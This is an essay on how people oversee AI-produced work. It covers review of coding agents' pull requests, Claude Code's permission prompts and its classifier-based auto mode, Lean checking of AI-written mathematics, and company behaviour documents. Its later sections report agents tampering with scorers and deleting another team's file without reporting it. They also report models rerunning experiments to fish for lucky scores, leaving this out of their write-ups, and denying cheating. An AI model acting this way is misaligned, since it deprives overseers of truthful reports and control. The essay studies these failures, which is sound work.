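Review time will probably increase, because engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it. If each engineer moved four hours a day from writing to reviewing, they would have 3.6 seconds per line, a fifth of the earlier 18 seconds. Tools would then have to check 80% of the code for engineers to have 18 seconds for each remaining line. If review time stayed at half an hour, tools would have to check about 98%.

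An earlier figure from Anthropic leads to a different conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Reading 800 lines at the old pace would take four hours, which is tedious but possible. Growth between the two quarters may explain some of the gap, but the figures may also measure different things, since a few engineers who each run dozens of agents can raise an average well above what is typical.

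Other organisations are adopting agents too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate that between 22% and 29% of more than 120,000 software projects were using coding agents in February 2026.

### Approving commands without reading them

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and file edit. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. Most commands are harmless and even a careful user would accept them, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless.

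To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Once per session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This decline fits the older experiments on vigilance.

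The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers who were. But by Anthropic's count, 62% of real users had at some time turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Users examined plans much more closely. When Claude presented a plan before starting work, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some rejections were probably just requests for a different approach, but they show that people were reading the plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, suggests a reason. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The shelter's programmer knows what the card form is for and can tell whether a plan fits, but would find it much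 harder to judge the twentieth command to install or move something.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

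That is probably right for people at their desks, but Kai could not have interrupted anything at three in the morning. About a third of interruptions were real supervision, in which users supplied missing technical information or corrected Claude, though another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

### A second model as the approver

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to another AI model. It launched this feature, auto mode, as a preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

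Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups. It allows actions that only read or search, and it allows edits to files inside the project. A classifier, which is a model that labels actions safe or unsafe, checks everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

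The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to steer the classifier toward a bad decision. They found that the classifier performed worse when they restored the explanations and the results of earlier actions. Human reviewers do not have this protection, since a pull request comes with the agent's description of what it did. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that these descriptions are sometimes wrong.

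In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier let through, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A second check by a person as inattentive as these testers adds almost nothing.

Real mistakes were harder for the classifier to catch. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and an early version of auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

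Anthropic was testing its own product, but Gomes and McPeak, writing for its competitor Cursor, a coding-tool company, also say that people eventually stop reading repeated requests carefully. Cursor has built its own automated reviewer too.

Automatic approval also creates more work later. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which people or automated tools then have to review.

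### Who reads the pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Recorded review | All agent changes | Agent changes in projects that both use | Human changes in those projects |
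|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The 61.4% figure reflects the projects where agents work more than how reviewers treat agents' changes. In projects with changes from both agents and people, people reviewed almost the same share of each, and agents' changes were less likely to go without any review. Some changes counted as unreviewed may still have been read, because a developer can read the code and merge it without leaving a comment.

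About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human changes. Duma and colleagues counted nearly all their other comments as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even the 30.1% overstates how many changes a person evaluated.

AI reviewers already do much of this work, but there is little evidence on how well they do it. Duma and colleagues summarise several earlier studies. In one study of more than 22,000 AI review comments, those that contained a specific piece of code were more likely to lead to a change. In others, AI reviewers saved people some effort but sometimes added comments without making reviews faster. Automated reviewers also handled simple changes more reliably than changes that required knowledge of the whole program. Counting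 the comments that programmers act on does not reveal the problems AI reviewers miss, just as counting clinicians' edits does not reveal the errors left in a reply.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that more review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for changes written by humans but a lower chance for those written by agents. Reviewers may comment on an agent's change mainly when something is wrong with it.

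### Acceptance, defects and later fixes

Most studies of agents' pull requests draw on one public dataset, AIDev, so their results are not fully independent. The studies also mainly cover 2025, when the models were considerably weaker than they are now.

| Measure | Sample | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | 9,428 agent pull requests, with human ones from the same 489 Python projects | 77% | About 85% |
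| Average comments before merging (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind | 2.24 | 1.54 |
| Later needed a confirmed fix (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 2,012 agent and 4,063 human merges | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Acceptance rates vary widely between agents. Projects merged 90% of the pull requests from Codex but only 38% of those from Devin. Rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent changes were clear failures by the agent. According to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), other common reasons are that a reviewer abandoned the pull request or that it duplicated another one.

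Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 projects and found that 45.1% of the accepted ones needed further changes before acceptance. In the Python projects, agents' changes merged only negligibly faster than people's.

The evidence on defects conflicts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix, compared with human changes in the same projects. They looked for later pull requests, within 30 days, that were labelled as fixes and touched the same files. They then used an AI model to judge whether each one corrected the earlier change, and checked samples of its judgments. The difference is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges,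 and the plausible range for the odds ratio is wide, from 1.10 to 2.39. The two studies covered different projects and identified bugs differently, and neither could count undiscovered bugs.

The agent that wrote the faulty change also submitted 69.6% of the fixes. An agent could therefore introduce a bug and repair it a week later without anyone on the team learning how that part of the program works.

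Researchers have also measured how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines and analysed them in 88 ways to see how much the result depended on the method. Code from agents that people supervised closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Code from Devin, which works more independently, changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses, but in only three once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which projects reversed Devin's changes more often than people's.

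Code may survive for years because it works or because nobody on the team understands it well enough to change it, so long survival is not necessarily a good sign.

### Is reading every line obsolete?

Some programmers think that reading every line no longer makes sense. People were never very thorough reviewers, they argue, and a third of human changes in Duma's shared projects had no recorded review. Tests apply the same checks to every change. Teams can also release a new version to 1% of users first, watch for errors and restore the old version if something goes wrong. On this view, the real approval happens once the change is running. Anthropic takes a similar position on agents' actions, describing effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

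Staged release works well for common, visible faults. If a service with a million users gives a new version to 10,000 of them, a crash that affects one user in 100 will produce about 100 reports. A fault that affects one in 100,000 will probably not appear in the trial, but will reach about ten people after the full release.

The opposing argument is that tests check only what someone thought to specify. The shelter's tests might confirm that the new form accepts a valid card and rejects an expired one. If nobody thought to test what happens to the existing monthly payment, the agent's code could start a second payment without stopping the first and still pass every test. Staged release would not help much, because both payments would succeed and the system would record no error until a donor complained. Restoring the old code would stop new double charges but would not refund anyone.

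Agents often write both the code and its tests, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Some agents also cheat to make a test pass. A proof checker can establish that a program meets a specification in every case, but somebody still has to write the right specification.

A human reader would catch the double charge only by knowing how the shelter's payments work, and critics of unread code worry that teams will lose this knowledge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which programmers felt less ownership of code as agents did more of the work. They also cite an older study of Windows, in which components with many minor contributors failed more often. In a third study they cite, people made 83.2% of the commits (recorded changes) in a sample of 508 files created by agents, so people still have to work on code they did not write. The agents' terms of service also make the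 human user legally responsible for that code.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because people can feel less ownership without understanding less. A study would have to test what teams know about their systems before and after they adopt agents. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions provides some support for a narrower claim, that somebody needs to understand what the software is supposed to do, but not necessarily how every line does it. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached a verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. Knowledge here meant knowledge of the problem rather than of programming, so an accountant could count as an expert on a script for closing the monthly books.

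If output has grown 45-fold, nobody can read every line as carefully as before, but a team can still choose which lines to read. The best choices are those where a mistake would go unnoticed or be hard to reverse, such as code that charges cards, deletes records or decides who has access to them. Despite its results with auto mode, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. The shelter's programmer could rely on tests to check a new layout for the donation page, but read the code that takes the money.

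## Mathematical papers written by AI and checked by proof software

A proof checker confirms that a mathematical argument holds in every case, not just the few a software test would try, by checking that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians can therefore leave much of the work of approval to a program, while doctors, police officers and editors have to do it themselves. Mathematicians still have to decide whether the program checked the right claim, and they disagree about whether anyone needs to understand a proof that has passed.

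### What a proof checker confirms

Lean, a programming language, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. A user writes a statement and its proof as code, and a core program called the kernel checks the proof. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only part of Lean that anyone has to trust. Everything else, including code from an AI model, serves to find a proof that the kernel will accept, so the kernel checks a careless or dishonest author's proof in the same way as a careful author's.

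*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly translating proofs into code has changed. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

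The checker can be wrong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean mathematics blog Xena, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false statement through. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes separate programs, such as Nanoda, that can recheck a proof. A false proof would then have to get past both Lean and the second program.

More often, the code does not contain a full proof. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will accept the code with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, which is an assumption that needs no proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) raised the problem of axioms and noted that many AI-written proofs did not compile, so Lean could not process them. These faults are easy to find because software can search for them.

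### A correct proof of the wrong statement

It is harder to tell whether the code states the theorem its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Here are three attempts to state it.

| Formal statement, for every whole number n ≥ 3 | What happens in Lean |
|---|---|
| aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all whole numbers a, b and c, including 0 | No proof can pass, because a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample |
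| aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c | A one-line proof passes: take a = b = c = 1, since 1 + 1 ≠ 1 |
| aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all positive whole numbers a, b and c | This is the real theorem, and Anthropic's proof ran to 13 million lines |

The mistake in the first row, which comes from Xena, does little harm because anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail. The mistake in the second row is more dangerous. The statement is true and the proof is correct, but replacing "all" with "some" has turned a problem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to solve into a trivial one. Lean cannot check which version the author meant.

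In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs. They practised with a game in which an AI model translated a theorem twice, once faithfully and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error. Police software can similarly plant a mention of a squirrel in a draft report to check that the officer has read it, but finding the error in the game also required understanding the text.

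Some statements are too long to check by eye. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to a Xena post, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions on the list. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

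If an error in a definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could pass, so Lean's acceptance of the proof is good evidence against that kind of mistake. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

A badly worded question can also let an AI system pass without answering it. Suppose a challenge asks for "true" or "false", with a proof that the answer is equivalent to a famous conjecture. The system could submit the conjecture itself as the answer, since any statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation for Comparator, a tool in Lean's package directory that matches proofs against set challenges, says that such answers always need a further check, possibly by a person.

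Someone must also compare the code with the written paper. Lean does not check the English text, so a paper can state a stronger result than its code proves, contain a gap in its argument that is absent from the formal proof, or fail to credit earlier work.

### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems, all by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single AI agent.

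The model made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those it attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems attempted. Specialists had failed for decades to solve many of these problems.

The thousands of failures matter for papers without a formal check, though they do not make a valid proof less valid. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. A screening process that caught 99% of the wrong proofs would still let 37 through, so about one published result in nine would be false. Lean removes this risk when it has checked the right statement, because a wrong proof does not compile.

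About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. A day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 papers that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Few people had found time to read the papers by then, so these counts are a poor guide to how many errors remain.

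Even when a paper has Lean code, its main theorem may not have been checked. According to the Xena post, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. The post's author expected the remaining code to pass the necessary tests, but as of November nobody had run them systematically.

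### Who chose, who checked and who signed

OpenAI chose which problems to give the model and which results to publish. It disclosed the number of attempts, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with short summaries of the model's reasoning. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders could not tell whether the model had written each proof in one go or had repeatedly revised it with Lean's help. Outsiders need this information to judge how much of the work the model did unaided, though not to check a finished proof.

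The *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) objected to the choice of problems on other grounds: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." OpenAI said it had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians. The association replied that the group's first advice was that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models at all. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, found the complaint that mathematicians had not asked for the work absurd. He imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested his mathematical identities.

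The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, reports that the release notes describe the papers as being at different stages of verification and warn that some without Lean code "could have issues". OpenAI in effect left some of the checking to its readers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that producing a result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed 20 hours to referee each paper, all 722 would take more than seven years of full-time work.

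Even where code exists, a reviewer may need the company's help to run it. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a 96-core machine.

OpenAI's announcement lists its author as "OpenAI". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that, after an earlier release in August, a spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of its results. The quick withdrawals in October, which OpenAI recorded on a public page, suggest that the company acted on that statement. But the announcement doesn't name anyone who read a particular paper and will answer questions about it, so it lacks the kind of sign-off that courts require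 from lawyers.

### A paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper and named its model Claude as the author. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A spinning globe is a rough illustration of the question. Almost every point moves, but the line through the poles stays in place, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace.

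The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the whole space and the single point zero, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers. The argument therefore had both checks before publication, while many of OpenAI's papers had neither in full, although five pages are much easier to check than 722 papers. The theorem's statement also uses standard notions, so an expert should be able to compare the formal version with the question far more easily than in the case of the finite simple groups.

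Naming Claude in the byline is unusually honest, because readers learn at once what wrote the paper. Most people in the postcard experiments left the AI out of the author field. However, a byline normally also identifies someone who can be held accountable for errors, and Claude cannot be. The researchers who confirmed the proof are closer to that role, so a fuller credit would name Claude for the argument and the researchers for checking it.

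### Five submissions and a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

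The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, more than twice the total of about 800 for the two previous editions. A limit on submissions per author does not cap the total if more people submit, though the list might have been longer without it.

On 1 October the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". In October submissions rose by another 4%, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

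The cap mainly affects very prolific submitters. One person posting OpenAI's 722 papers at two a month would need 30 years, though co-authors could take turns submitting. OpenAI posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. The cap wouldn't affect someone who posts one AI-written paper a year. It saves moderators some work but doesn't separate good papers from bad ones.

STOC's video does test the paper's author, though not strictly, because an author can read out an explanation that AI wrote, just as an officer can sign a statement about a report they haven't read. A live conversation would reveal more. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their papers, and to consider at most three papers written since July 2026, plus any earlier ones.

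### Must an author understand a correct result?

An author's explanation does not make a proof that Lean has checked any more correct. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and a checker can provide much of both even if nobody follows the argument. Since at least 1976, when a computer worked through the many cases of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have accepted proofs that no person could check by hand. If someone with no training used AI to solve a famous problem, a rule like STOC's could keep the solution out of the conference. A video may also favour confident speakers over good mathematicians.

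Those who want authors to understand their papers can reply that mathematicians want more from a proof than a true statement. Aaronson expects that if the right specialists understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could use them in all sorts of new ways, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven experts in formal proof who are generally optimistic about AI, still warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

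The two sides partly mean different things by "understanding". Somebody always has to understand the theorem's statement, because otherwise nobody knows what the checker has approved. Without a formal proof, somebody also has to follow the whole argument, and an author who can't is leaving their own job to the referees. Once a checker has verified a proof of the right statement, people can rely on the result without following the proof, but they still need to follow it to teach the ideas or build on them.

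STOC's requirement therefore makes sense for a conference, where people come to learn from the authors and where a paper can help someone get a job. It would be a poor rule for a public archive of checked theorems, which could record that no person yet understands a proof. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences at which mathematicians study major results produced by AI, so people may come to understand some of these papers after publication.

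## Rules that tell models when to propose and when to act

No program can check a grant application or a letter to a patient the way Lean checks a proof. The person who approves one relies partly on the AI's behaviour, including whether it stops before an irreversible step and reports its work truthfully. AI companies describe the behaviour they want in public documents, which also guide training. Two of the most detailed are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

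### Two descriptions of a good assistant

The Model Spec centres on a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's firm rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built a product on the model, then the user's. According to OpenAI's March 2026 explainer, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this part also covers vague instructions, where an agent has to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its side effects on the world. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also lists ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, such as expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

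Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, mainly for Claude to read. In it, Anthropic relies more on judgment than on rules and asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Anthropic also acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
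|---|---|---|
| Staying within the task | Keep to an agreed scope; when changing one aspect of a text, leave the rest alone | Do what the user has asked and authorised, reading instructions neither too literally nor too liberally |
| Asking first | Limit side effects, and pause for approval where the agreed scope requires it | Keep working where possible, but take special care before destructive actions |
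| The user's choices | Inform the user's decision and pursue no agenda of the model's own | Point out apparent mistakes, then respect the decision |
| Another person's voice | Users can set the tone, style and role | Writing to order is not lying, but Claude must not deceive outsiders for a user |
| Reporting | Be honest about whether the model did what the user asked | Be honest about what Claude did and did not do, its confidence and its mistakes |

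### "Finish this grant application and submit it"

Suppose the night shelter's fundraiser has half-finished an application to a city foundation for money to repair the kitchen. The fundraiser gives an AI agent the charity's files and the password for the foundation's website, and tells it to finish the application and submit it. The form still needs a description of the shelter's work and the number of people it took in last winter. It also has a box to tick to declare, in the director's name, that everything in the application is correct.

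Both companies would want the agent to write the missing parts and leave the fundraiser's finished paragraphs alone, even if it could improve them. If the agent thinks the charity is more likely to get money for beds than for a kitchen, it can say so, but the charity decides what to ask for.

The number of guests is 400 in the annual report but 4,000 in an old appeal letter. The agent should use the audited figure and tell the fundraiser about the other one. It can write in the charity's voice without being dishonest, because the fundraiser asked it to and the claims are the charity's. Inventing a guest who slept in the snow would be dishonest, because the foundation might give money based on that story.

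The instruction to submit is harder to interpret. The fundraiser gave it plainly, so an agent that asks "Shall I submit?" could seem to be ignoring it. Needless questions are also harmful, because people who receive many permission requests stop reading them. But the fundraiser hasn't seen the new paragraphs, and the director hasn't agreed to the declaration. The fundraiser may be entitled to authorise the submission, but probably cannot authorise the agent to state that the director has checked it.

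A professional grant writer would normally send the client the final version before submitting it, so Claude has a good reason to stop at that point. Anthropic also tells Claude that pausing for confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Submitting a form destroys nothing, but a false declaration is hard to take back. Under the Model Spec, the decision depends more on the scope that the user and the agent have agreed on, and the instruction "submit it" arguably puts submission within that scope. A model trained on either document could reasonably submit the form or stop for confirmation first.

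What the agent should do depends more on how the foundation's website works than on the differences between the documents. If applicants can change their answers until the deadline, the agent could submit the application and ask the fundraiser to check it afterwards, provided the director has approved the declaration. If submission is final and the deadline is midnight, the agent should ask about the declaration at four o'clock and write the missing paragraphs while it waits. Anthropic recommends roughly this for long tasks, where Claude should look for ways to ask a person a question without stopping work. If nobody replies by midnight, the agent should not submit the application and should say that it hasn't, even though the charity may lose the grant.

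### How good the work is

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the research group Epoch AI's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, so a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 was good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the tests and now partly automates it, but when asked for a chart in Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered one despite having many examples to follow.

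*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, but that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A fundraiser who wants alternatives for the grant application may have to ask for them, because the model is likely to develop its first idea. The fundraiser should also be wary of the model's choice between its own paragraph and a colleague's, because it may favor its own. Someone who reads only the chosen paragraph wouldn't know if the colleague's was better.

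### When a model reports on its own work

In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying kind of mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An approver who read only the conclusions would have been misled about the models and would not have known that the setup was faulty.

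In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe reports that misled readers about success. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train AI models and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Researchers compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no real improvement.

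Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores vary randomly around the old result with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but someone who runs it ten times and reports only the best score will see a gain of about 1.5 points.

The models' working notes showed that both had recognised the problem. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's report did not mention reruns at all. Neither report properly credited earlier work. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

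They judge that the write-ups contained nothing directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful or already existed. Anthropic's document tells Claude not to create false impressions with technically true statements or selective framing, and OpenAI's tells its models not to withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. These omissions by Fable 5 and Sol fell short of their makers' standards, and readers could have discovered them only by looking at the runs.

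### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

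Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest of the 20 scores, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest score, at 62.8%. The seven lowest scores all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the two companies' methods may be working, though the test does not show whether their behaviour documents are the reason.

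An average can also hide a weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Its user would be safe with most tasks but not with one that resembled the bad scenario. The scores don't predict how often an agent will cheat when working for a particular charity or company, because the tasks there may offer more or fewer shortcuts.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a worry that a model willing to cheat when little is at stake may also cheat when the stakes are higher. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

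Denying the cheating does more harm than the cheating itself to someone who reads only the summaries. Suppose the shelter gives an agent 100 jobs and it cheats on ten of them. If it admits to all ten, the director knows which ones to redo. If it admits to only two, the director receives 98 reports of success and cannot tell which eight are false. In the grant application, the agent might type "6" for the number of staff because the website rejects an empty field, then report that the application went in successfully. That report would be true, but the charity would have made a false statement to a funder.

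The director could avoid this by opening the submitted form instead of relying on the report. The agent can help by listing each answer it supplied and the source file, which makes a wrong answer quicker to find. A receipt from the foundation's website would prove that the agent submitted something, but not that the contents were right.

User complaints suggest that doing too much is a more common problem than faking success. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public forums. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). It rated almost four in five reports as causing little or no lasting harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they may undercount well-disguised fake results, which users are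 less likely to notice than a paragraph rewritten without permission.

### Articles under a model's name

Before it named Claude as the author of a mathematical paper, Anthropic had twice published other writing under a model's name.

The first attempt was Claude Explains, a blog of mostly practical articles about using Claude. Its home page described it as a place "where Claude is writing on every topic under the sun". In June 2025 a spokesperson told TechCrunch that subject experts and editors improved Claude's drafts by adding insights, examples and context. So Claude wrote the drafts, and staff reviewed and rewrote them before publication. A reader who saw only the home page would have given Claude too much credit, and could not have told which sentences staff had written. Anthropic took the blog down about a week after TechCrunch's article.

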